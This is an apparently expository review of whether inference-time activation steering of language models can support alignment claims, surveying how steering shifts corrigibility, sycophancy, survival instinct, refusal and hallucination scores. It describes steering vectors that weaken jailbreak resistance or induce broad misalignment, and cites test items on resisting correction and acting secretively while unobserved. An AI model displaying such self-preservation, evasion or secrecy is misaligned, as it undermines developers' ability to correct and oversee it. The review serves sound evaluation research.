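# Can inference-time steering support claims that a language model is aligned? The evidence and the evaluation it requires

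## What steering does and what an alignment claim adds

Inference-time steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing the trained model itself. A developer who wants a chatbot to flatter users less could retrain it or add instructions to its prompt. To steer it instead, the developer finds a pattern in its internal computation that goes with flattery and subtracts that pattern whenever the model runs. Researchers have applied steering to truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction from developers). People have much the same properties in mind when they call a model aligned, which roughly means that it acts as its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Papers on steering therefore often present their results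 as progress on alignment.

### From activations to a steering vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights, the parameters that determine what each layer computes, stay fixed once training ends.

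Since the layers work by adding to a shared vector, the residual stream, an experimenter can add to it too. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second set from the first. It then added the difference while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The steered model produced a declaration of love, where the unsteered model had produced an insult. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models used, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token, so "Love minus Hate" is a direction in 1,600-dimensional space.

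A single pair of words is a noisy source, because the two differ in more than sentiment. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same two-option question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations at that letter. The steering vector is

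v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

and during inference the experimenter replaces each activation h at the chosen layer, for every token after the user's prompt, with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative strength pushes away from the behaviour.

Suppose activations have only three dimensions. One pair gives h⁺ = (3, 1, 2) and h⁻ = (1, 1, 1), a difference of (2, 0, 1). Another gives (2, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 1), a difference of (2, 0, −1). The mean difference is v = (2, 0, 0). The middle number, which might track the topic of the question, is the same within each pair, so it drops out. The last number rises by 1 in one pair and falls by 1 in the other, so it averages to zero. Steering a new activation, (0.5, 3, 1), with a strength of 1 moves it to (2.5, 3, 1), about where the positive examples lie. A strength of 2 moves it to (4.5, 3, 1), beyond any of the examples, which is one reason strong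 steering tends to spoil the text. If the last number had risen by 1 in both pairs, v would have been (2, 0, 1), and the calculation could not have separated the part that belonged to the behaviour from the part that merely accompanied it.

The plain average has a mathematical justification. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, looked for the single vector v that minimises the expected squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. The solution is the mean difference. However, this result concerns distances between activations, and the objective covers only negative examples, while steering also shifts activations that are already on the positive side. When they steered a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters towards corrigibility, the mean difference gave the best overall score of the methods they compared. Yet on the questions where the unsteered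 model already favoured the corrigible answer, the probability of that answer fell by 44 percentage points.

Instead of adding a direction, an experimenter can remove it. The formula is

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

in which h·v, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far h extends along v. In the toy case h·v = 1 and ‖v‖² = 4, so a quarter of v comes off and (0.5, 3, 1) becomes (0, 3, 1). Addition moves every activation by the same amount; removal takes away whatever amount is there, which can be nothing. Either way, a result belongs to one steering setting: a particular vector, layer, set of token positions and strength.

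*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews a related family of methods that also keep the weights frozen but act on the choice of tokens, for instance by using a reward score to guide which one comes next. Steering, as the term is used here, does not include those methods.

### The founding results

Three papers from 2023 made the case for steering as an alignment technique. They concern small models several generations behind current ones, but later work still builds on their methods and their way of arguing.

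*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports that a simple classifier reading LLaMA-7B's activations could separate true answers from false ones far more reliably than the model produced true answers, with a gap of 40%. Li, Patel and colleagues trained one such classifier for every attention head (a component within a layer that carries information between tokens), chose the heads whose classifiers were most accurate, and shifted the activations there in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, this doubled the main score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

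The abstract calls that score truthfulness, but it is the product of two ratings, how often the answers are true and how often they are informative. The second rating is included because a model can achieve perfect truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything. With Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to about 84%. Li and colleagues described this trade-off and did not claim that their method was "anywhere near sufficient" to ensure truthful answers.

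In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted directions for a wider range of concepts, including honesty, morality, power-seeking and emotion. They usually took the direction along which the differences between contrasting prompts varied most. Adding a fixed honesty direction gave a modest gain on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Computing a new vector for each input, by running the input under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, gave a much larger gain but more than tripled the computation. The results most relevant to alignment were lower scores for power-seeking and immoral acts in text-based games, and these came from training small adapter matrices attached to the model. They are therefore evidence about a form of fine-tuning rather than about steering with frozen weights.

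Panickssery and colleagues used CAA to steer the chat versions of Llama 2 on seven behaviours, including corrigibility, sycophancy, refusal and the "survival instinct". They measured the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, then had GPT-4 rate how strongly open-ended answers showed the behaviour. Most scores moved in the intended direction, but in the 13-billion-parameter model, either adding or subtracting the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophancy score.

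| Source | Model | Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Alpaca | Free answers, true × informative | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Alpaca | Multiple choice, accuracy | 27.8% | 31.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | Multiple choice, fixed vector | 35.9% | 42.4% |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | Multiple choice, vector per input | 35.9% | 54.0% |
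| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | Multiple choice, corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | Multiple choice, sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Free answers, corrigibility (GPT-4 rating) | 2.82 | 4.70 |

Steering is attractive partly because it is quick and easy to adjust. Producing a CAA vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two, so the time saved at this scale was modest. An operator can also change the steering strength or switch the vector off without retraining the model. For alignment specifically, Li and colleagues added that training a model to please a human or AI rater might reward deception, whereas steering doesn't involve a rater.

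Steering leaves a model's weights frozen, but that doesn't show how much it changes the model. Li and colleagues pointed out that their intervention amounts to adding one constant vector per layer, which anyone can write permanently into the model's bias terms, and they published a model edited this way. The edited model and the steered one behave alike.

The gains also vary between models. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran Inference-Time Intervention on newer models and used GPT-4 to judge whether their free-form answers to TruthfulQA were true. The share of true answers rose from 45.5% to 50.4% on Llama-3-8B but fell from 48.4% to 47.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. The measure differs from the 2023 one, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but neither model's share came close to doubling.

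### Six claims inside "steering works"

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that CAA contributes to AI systems that are "controllable and aligned with human values". Weng and colleagues present their own method as a contribution to more reliable and aligned systems. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the phrase "test-time alignment" for something narrower, the adaptation of a model's output to a given reward score, and they warn that optimised steering can exploit a flawed evaluator without improving the answers. One word is doing several jobs here. When someone reports that steering works, the report can mean any of the following:

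1. A test score moved.
2. The answers the model writes freely changed.
3. The intended concept caused the change.
4. Little else changed.
5. The effect holds on new and hostile inputs.
6. The steered system is safer in use.

An alignment claim in the ordinary sense is the last of these six claims, or close to it. Most of the evidence concerns the first two. Steering is promising, but none of the six claims follows from the one before, so anyone who claims a safety benefit for it has to show that benefit with tests of the specific claim they are making.

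**From a test score to written answers.** Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, used CAA to make a model more corrigible and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose to authorise the change when the options (A) and (B) were printed under the question. Without them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. One exchange doesn't show how common such reversals are, but it does show that a multiple-choice result may not carry over to written answers. The general problem is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it names. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that where this validity is low a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". Steering can also improve written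 answers while barely changing multiple-choice accuracy. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons on LLaMA-7B, the combined score for free answers rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, while multiple-choice accuracy went only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

A change in a model's answers doesn't show that steering worked through the intended concept, because almost any sufficiently large push on the activations will change what the model writes. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore treats whether steering has an effect and whether that effect can be attributed to a concept as separate questions. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, whose statements match the facts, from an honest one, whose statements match its own internal beliefs. A higher TruthfulQA score could come from greater truthfulness, greater honesty or plain caution. Li and colleagues compared their truthful vector with a random direction. The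 score was 30.5% with no steering, 31.2% with the random direction and 42.3% with their vector. But the random direction also barely disturbed the model. The KL divergence, which measures how far next-token probabilities moved, was 0.02 for the random direction and 0.27 for the truthful one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a different push would have raised the score if it had disturbed the model as much as the truthful vector did.

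Zou and colleagues proposed a stricter standard with four kinds of experiment, which test whether the activation pattern tracks the concept, whether adding the pattern changes behaviour, whether removing it degrades performance, and whether putting it back restores what was lost. A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. When they compared methods of finding a direction for utility (how desirable a situation is), the method that identified the concept most accurately produced a direction that had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

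A steering vector can represent exactly the intended concept and still do damage, because the model may use the same activations for unrelated tasks. Weng and colleagues built a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that uses a gate to decide which queries to steer. When they removed the gate and steered every query, Qwen2.5-7B still resisted 97% of the attacks in one test set, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 97% to 34%. Steering can also damage safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering changes how often jailbreaks succeed, and attributes this to a partial overlap between steering vectors and the direction that governs refusal. According to *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), which tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, existing large benchmarks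 are not enough to check for such effects where safety is at stake.

A side-effect audit covers only the inputs it tests. Li and colleagues made a reasonable early attempt to go further. They applied their TruthfulQA directions unchanged to three other question sets and found gains of 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. All three tests were multiple-choice comparisons, and none involved anyone trying to defeat the steering. Weng and colleagues concede that someone could word a harmful prompt so that their gate misses it and the steering never switches on. A researcher who picks the best steering strength for each test also has not shown that any single strength works across all of them. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) identifies this gap in earlier steering benchmarks, which did not directly test whether a method stays reliable in one fixed configuration.

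Even if a steering effect holds under attack, a system's safety in use also depends on the tools it can operate, the length of its conversations and who controls the steering. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering across several safety-related behaviours, states that it is unclear whether its findings transfer to agentic settings, in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Steering can also make a model less safe. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes vectors, extracted from models fine-tuned on narrow insecure data, that produced broadly harmful behaviour in a target model at higher rates than the fine-tuning itself had. Testing a model without steering therefore reveals little about its safety with a vector applied, and the paper recommends that safety evaluations cover the steering that developers actually deploy as well as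 the weights.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two inferences can each be well supported while the chain joining them is not, because the object, the population or the conditions change between them. The CAA paper contains a small example. Its tabulated scores for free answers come from the 7-billion-parameter model, steered at layer 13, while the table showing little loss of general knowledge comes from the 13-billion-parameter model, steered at layer 14. Even if both tables are accurate, they do not establish that any single steering setting made free answers more corrigible and left the model's knowledge intact.

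## Multiple-choice tests

Much of the evidence that steering changes behaviour comes from multiple-choice questions with two options. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example in which the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The question tests for "myopic reward", a preference for smaller rewards that come sooner. Option (A) is the 100 dollars and option (B) the 10, so B is the matching answer, the one that shows the behaviour. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the natural next token is a letter. The experimenter runs the model on this prompt with and without the steering vector and compares how strongly it favours B over A, which doesn't require the model to write an answer.

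### Turning a preference into a score

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a raw score called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Panickssery and colleagues reported the average probability of the matching letter over their test questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the logit difference instead:

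m = logit(matching letter) − logit(opposite letter)

The model favours the matching answer when m is above zero. If the experimenter ignores every token except the two letters, as Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, does, the probability of the matching answer follows directly from m:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose the unsteered model gives A a logit of 3.0 and B a logit of 1.0. Then m = −2 and the probability of B is 0.12. Steering changes the logits to 2.0 and 2.5, so m rises to 0.5 and the probability of B rises to 0.62. The gain on this question is 2.5 in m and 0.50 in probability. Accuracy is a cruder measure that captures only the switch in the preferred letter from A to B.

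On a single question, m and p always move in the same direction, but their averages over many questions can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two questions, and steering lowers m from 0 to −1.5 on the first and raises it from 4 to 8 on the second. The average logit difference rises from 2 to 3.25, but the average probability falls from 0.74 to 0.59, because the second answer was already almost certain and its probability could barely rise. The average logit difference can therefore increase because steering makes a model surer of answers it would have chosen anyway. Probability cannot exceed 1, and this limit matters in practice because *Llama 2* and its successors already give many of the answers that developers want. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports steering its models away from corrigibility because they were already so corrigible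 that steering towards it changed less.

Comparing only the probabilities of A and B can also mislead. If strong steering lowered the probability of B to 0.003 and of A to 0.001, the formula would still give B a score of 0.75, although the model would almost certainly write something else. Tan and colleagues checked for this and found that A and B consistently had the two highest logits on their prompts.

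### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how the effect of steering varies from question to question. They applied CAA to 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of model-written questions about personality, opinions and risky tendencies such as power-seeking. Each dataset from that collection had 1,000 questions, of which 40% were used to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the test. The main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with some checks on two others.

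"Steerability" is the slope of the straight line that best fits the average logit difference on a test at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If the average rises by 1 each time the strength increases by 0.5, steerability is 2. It can also be calculated for a single question. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to encourage.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half were negative. Corrigibility did comparatively well, with most questions clustered around a high slope, but the questions on myopic reward split into two clusters. Many behaviours had a typical slope so low that the paper calls them unsteerable. The questions may have been poor, or the behaviour may not correspond to a single direction in the model's activations. A poor choice of layer doesn't seem to be the reason,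 since a new search on the worst datasets picked the same layer as before for nearly all of them.

The average logit difference can rise even when it falls on a large share of the questions, because large gains can outweigh small losses. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference through the intended behaviour, but also shifts it by 2 in favour of the letter B. Questions whose matching answer is B gain 3, and questions whose matching answer is A lose 1. With equal numbers of each, the average rises by 1 although the logit difference falls on half the questions.

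Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while a vector for a dataset on self-awareness worked better when the matching answer was A. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", most vectors worked better towards "Yes". These biases accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others. They remained even though the researchers had randomised which letter held the matching answer before computing the vectors. Correcting for a model's standing preference for one letter would not help either, because the correction shifts the scores with and without steering by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged.

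Steering can lower the logit difference on a question without changing the model's answer. The share of questions that move the wrong way includes falls of 0.1 as well as falls of 3, so it overstates how many answers steering changes for the worse. For a safety claim, the share is still more useful than the average change. Someone who adds a vector to make a model accept correction needs to know whether it does the opposite in a third of cases, and the average doesn't show that.

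The same study tested whether a vector computed under one prompt still works under another. For example, for a dataset on whether the model believes it is being watched, the researchers added "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or to the user's message. The behaviours that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. However, the effects were weaker on average under the altered prompts, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This relationship was weak, but it is a concern for alignment, because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show.

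### Why some behaviours steer badly

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations used to compute the vector. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. They first tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, adding instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. All seven produced a positive average effect, but each also moved the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

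Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects, and moved fewer questions the wrong way, on datasets whose training pairs were more consistent. They measured consistency by the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. This similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The toy example used earlier to introduce CAA shows how differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Its two differences, (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), each have a length of about 2.2, and their average, (2, 0, 0), has a length of 2, so little cancels out. If the differences were (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) instead, each would have a length of about 3.2, but their average, (1, 0, 0), would have a length of only 1 and would describe neither pair well. Braun, whose master's thesis extends the joint paper, found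 this kind of cancellation in the real data. The individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that steered best, and more than four times as long in those that steered worst. The lengths varied by a similar proportion in all the datasets, so the problem seems to be the directions.

A second predictor is how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Project every training activation onto the line through the two averages, and the discriminability index is

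d′ = (distance between the two means) / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the matching and opposite examples along that line. Set the means at +1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and with bell-shaped distributions only about 2% of the opposite examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If both are 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do. One fixed push along the line cannot suit all the examples in the second case, and datasets with a low d′ did steer worse.

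Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training prompts won't fix it. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions (cosine similarities ran from 0.07 to 0.86) but succeeded and failed on much the same datasets. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one model and one steering method. Braun also acknowledges that the results are correlations, and that the test always used the same prompt format, which may have favoured vectors built with that format. The practical value of the two predictors is clearer than the causal explanation, because a researcher can calculate both before steering and drop the behaviours that look unlikely to work.

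### Results across models

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested steering on more recent models in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They tried 22 layers and five strengths for each behaviour, picked the best combination on 50 validation questions and tested it on another 50. The table gives the share of test questions on which the model preferred the matching answer, before and after steering.

| Behaviour | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
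|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 0.24 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.34 → 0.92 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.90 |
| Hallucination | 0.32 → 0.96 | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.68 → 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.48 → 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 → 0.78 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.62 → 0.74 |

These large effects show that a careful search can make CAA work well on this kind of test. The index d′ greatly reduced the computation the search needed. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the best available gain, and choosing among the top three layers recovered 97%. Predicting whether steering would succeed on a given question was harder and worked only for datasets with a high d′.

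With 50 questions, though, the smallest gain in the table, on sycophancy in Llama, amounts to one extra question. The figures also don't settle the problem that Tan and colleagues raised. Myopic reward, one of their examples of poor steering, has the largest gain in the table, on Gemma. The two studies used different models, and Hundia and colleagues used strengths of up to 10, but the studies also used different measures. Accuracy doesn't capture a weakened preference unless the answer changes.

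How well steering results carry over between models depends partly on what is measured. Tan and colleagues found that the order of behaviours from easiest to hardest to steer was similar for Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) measured whether methods reached a useful level of performance on each model, and found that they often did not. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Their three methods did not include CAA, and their tasks did not cover behaviours such as sycophancy or corrigibility. The results are therefore a reason for caution about generalising from a few models, rather than a direct test of alignment steering.

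One of the methods, DoLa, adjusts token probabilities by comparing the model's last layer with an earlier one. It is not steering as defined here, but it was tested on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.32 on the first Llama model, whose family was the only one with results in the original DoLa paper, and from 0.23 to 0.26 on Pythia, another open model. Of the other eight models, five did not change and three got worse. Da Silva and colleagues also found a flaw in the original scoring, which added up values that were not proper probabilities and could favour an answer for its length. On a score that measures how much probability goes to the true answers, Llama rose from 0.41 to 0.64 under the original calculation, but only from 0.41 to 0.52 under the corrected one.

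The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress a few worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that should let the model do the task without seeing the examples. In these tests, the model had to produce the answer itself. With default settings, function vectors succeeded in only 20% of the combinations of model and task, where success meant reaching 90% of the performance that five worked examples gave. An extensive search over settings raised that to 52%, and task vectors succeeded in 35%. The researchers found no clear link between these differences and the models' architecture.

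Both conclusions can be true, because the same behaviours may be relatively easy to steer in two models while the effect is strong enough to be useful in only one.

### What the format can establish

Multiple-choice tests are popular because they are quick to run and easy to score. Each question takes a single pass through the model at each steering setting, so a researcher can compare dozens of layers and thousands of questions. The matching answer is fixed in advance, so scoring doesn't require a model judge, which could make mistakes or react to the wording of its instructions. Tan and colleagues accept that free writing is what ultimately matters, but argue that it is hard to score objectively.

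They also argue that the chosen letter reflects more than a preference for that letter, because once a model has begun its reply with A or B, the rest of the reply usually fits that option. Panickssery and colleagues observed the same thing when they supplied the letter of a sycophantic option themselves, and Llama 2 went on to give reasons for agreeing with the user. This is decent evidence that the printed options engage something related to the behaviour. It does not show that the model would take the same position if no options were printed, and the next section covers cases where it doesn't.

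Effects can also repeat very well on new questions of the same kind. Raj reports a rank correlation of 0.945 between gains on the questions used to choose a setting and gains on held-out data. Panickssery and colleagues instead compared layers on the same 50 questions they used for their reported results, which tends to overstate the chosen layer's effect. The distortion is probably small here, since neighbouring layers did about equally well and the best layer was similar for all seven behaviours. Later studies, including those by Tan and colleagues and Hundia and colleagues, used separate questions to make this choice.

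Even when the test questions were not used to build the vector, they closely resemble the ones that were. A CAA vector comes from the answer letters of two-option questions, and the test measures its effect on the choice of letter in more such questions, often written by the same author or generating model. A good result shows that steering shifts the model's preference between two given answers, in that format and on average. The share of questions that moved the wrong way and a breakdown by answer letter, if reported, show how dependable the shift is. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses the format as a "sanity check rather than a primary metric" alongside tests on written answers, which is about the right role for it. Resistance to hostile prompts needs separate tests, such as the role-play and encoded attacks in *FaithSteer-BENCH*.

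One item in Tan and colleagues' data asks the model whether it would say, "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved." A vector that moves the answer from "Yes" to "No" changes which statements the model endorses, but a choice between two letters cannot show whether the model would act secretively if given a task and the opportunity.

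## Tests on freely written answers

A free-form test has the steered model write its own answer, as it would in ordinary use, and scores the text. This is closer than multiple choice to the behaviour that alignment claims are about, but written answers are harder to score, and the results so far are less consistent.

In 2024, Pres and colleagues argued that success on multiple-choice questions does not establish success on freely written answers. Their main example was the corrigibility vector described earlier, which worked only when the options (A) and (B) followed the question. With or without these options, a system prompt told Llama 2 7B Chat that it was not controllable and should never let a user change its goals, so the vector had to overcome an explicit instruction. Each reply was a single random sample.

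### Scoring prewritten answers

Pres and colleagues set four requirements for a test of steering. The test should use open-ended contexts like those where developers would apply the vector, account for the model's confidence in its tokens, give scores that are comparable between behaviours, and compare the steered model with the unsteered one.

They illustrated the point about confidence with a vector for myopic reward. Asked to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year, the steered model replied "I would prefer the latter", so the vector appeared to have failed. But after "I would prefer the", the tokens "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random sample could easily have given the opposite answer. Most of the other likely tokens, such as "shorter", were also short-sighted, whereas none of the unsteered model's ten most likely tokens were.

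Measures that suit only one topic can't be used to compare results across topics. Turner and colleagues tested a vector for weddings by counting words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", but no such list exists for honesty.

To meet these requirements, Pres and colleagues measured probabilities instead of reading text. They took 50 open questions for each behaviour and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each question, one matching the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They then computed each continuation's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the text, under both the unsteered and the steered model. They rescaled each model's scores by a reference value, the average of the scores for its most likely opposite continuation and its least likely matching one.

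They then sorted the matching and opposite continuations by their unsteered scores, putting those with the most room for improvement first. These were the least likely matching continuations and the most likely opposite ones. For the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each list, they measured how much the scores of the matching continuations rose on average and how much those of the opposite ones fell. Good steering makes both numbers positive. The table gives the results for the first 25%.

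| Method and direction | Rise in matching answers | Fall in opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, towards truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, towards corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, towards myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Inference-Time Intervention worked as intended. The corrigibility vector made resistant answers less likely without making corrigible answers more likely, and the myopia vector made both myopic answers and their opposites less likely. A test that only compared the two answers would score both results as successes, because the opposite answers fell further. But the probability that both answers lost must have gone to other text, which the test doesn't identify. A fall in the opposite answers is enough for some purposes, such as reducing toxic output, where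 a developer mainly needs toxic answers to become rare.

The method only approximates free writing, because Llama assigns probabilities to sentences GPT-4 wrote instead of writing its own. Llama might never produce some of those sentences. Pres and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it less serious because they compared the same sentences before and after steering. That answers part of the objection, but the method still misses mistakes that build up, as when an odd word early in an answer leads to a worse sentence later. Llama predicts each token from the prewritten text, so its own mistakes never affect what follows. The differences in the table are also small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

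### Why later results disagree

Later studies had the steered model write its own answers. They reached different conclusions about whether the multiple-choice results still hold, partly because they addressed different questions.

Im and Li tested whether the best steering method on multiple-choice questions is also the best in open writing. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference used in CAA beat the alternatives for all seven behaviours they tested. For the free-form test, they removed the options from held-out questions, built new vectors from pairs of written answers, and had GPT-4 rate the steered model's replies from 0 to 10. They scored each method by its average rating with the vector added minus its average rating with the vector subtracted. The mean difference came first for four behaviours and second for the other three, behind the classifier-based method from Inference-Time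 Intervention. The ranking therefore carried over fairly well, except on corrigibility, where the classifier scored 7.58 and the mean difference 2.28.

That score leaves out the unsteered model, which can hide a serious problem. For refusal, the mean difference scored 0.4, apparently a small success, from ratings of 10 with the vector added and 9.6 with it subtracted. Two other methods used much shorter vectors, which probably changed the model very little, and their ratings were all between 4.3 and 4.6. If the unsteered model was also in that range, subtracting the refusal vector made the model refuse far more, when it was meant to make it refuse less.

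Raj included the unsteered model and found that the result depended on the behaviour. The study used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 24 open prompts for each of three behaviours. Raj used two-option questions both to build the CAA vectors and to choose the layer and strength. The chosen settings had the strongest effect among those that kept the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within three percentage points, and they then stayed fixed. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, with no information about which model had written it or whether steering was on.

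| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved as intended in both directions, and more on questions about AI research than on political ones. Refusal fell when Raj subtracted the vector but did not rise when Raj added it. Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. On Im and Li's measure, refusal would score 0.26, which looks like a modest success, and hallucination would score about zero, as if steering had no effect.

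The hallucination result is consistent with steering disturbing the model's recall of facts in either direction. Unfamiliar questions alone don't seem to explain it. Raj applied the same hallucination vectors, at the same settings, to a two-option version of TruthfulQA, and hallucination moved in the intended direction in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. The open prompts differed in content as well as format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, but it suggests that free writing was the main difficulty.

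When an answer reached the length limit, Raj ran it again with a limit of 4,096 tokens. If it still didn't finish, Raj dropped all three answers to that prompt, so that every comparison used the same prompts. This removed only 12 of 288 triplets (4%), but all of them came from Llama 3.1 in two settings. Subtracting the refusal vector produced unfinished answers to 7 of 24 prompts, and adding the hallucination vector did so for 5 of 24. These unfinished answers are failures too, but the averages in the table leave them out and multiple-choice tests can't detect them.

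Hundia and colleagues obtained much larger effects on freely written answers when they built the vectors from such answers. They used system prompts to tell each of three models to show a behaviour or its opposite, and built the vectors from the resulting activations. At test time they removed these instructions and added the vector. They searched the same layers as in their multiple-choice tests, but chose the best layer and strength by the effect on written answers to 32 validation prompts. A model judge then scored the answers to 32 test prompts, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

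Steering with vectors averaged over all the tokens of an answer raised the corrigibility score from 0.38 to 0.99 on Qwen3.5 9B and from 0.59 to 0.97 on Gemma 2 9B. The results depended heavily on which tokens the vector came from. On Llama 3.1 8B, a hallucination vector averaged over the answer raised the score from 0.26 to 0.98, while one from the answer's last token raised it only from 0.25 to 0.39. For survival instinct on Qwen, the averaged vector raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.45, but a vector from the last token of the prompt raised it from 0.41 to 0.99.

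The source of the vector could therefore explain much of the disagreement. Pres and colleagues, like Raj, applied vectors from answer letters to open questions, while Hundia and colleagues, like Im and Li, built new vectors from written answers. A vector taken at an answer letter records the model's state as it chooses A or B and, as the previous section described, can include a preference for one letter that is no use in an open answer.

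How researchers choose the steering setting probably matters too. Hundia and colleagues searched for the layer and strength that worked best on written answers. Raj searched on two-option questions and ruled out settings that reduced general ability too much, so Raj's smaller effects are not surprising. Panickssery and colleagues showed with corrigibility ratings that vectors from answer letters can still work in open writing.

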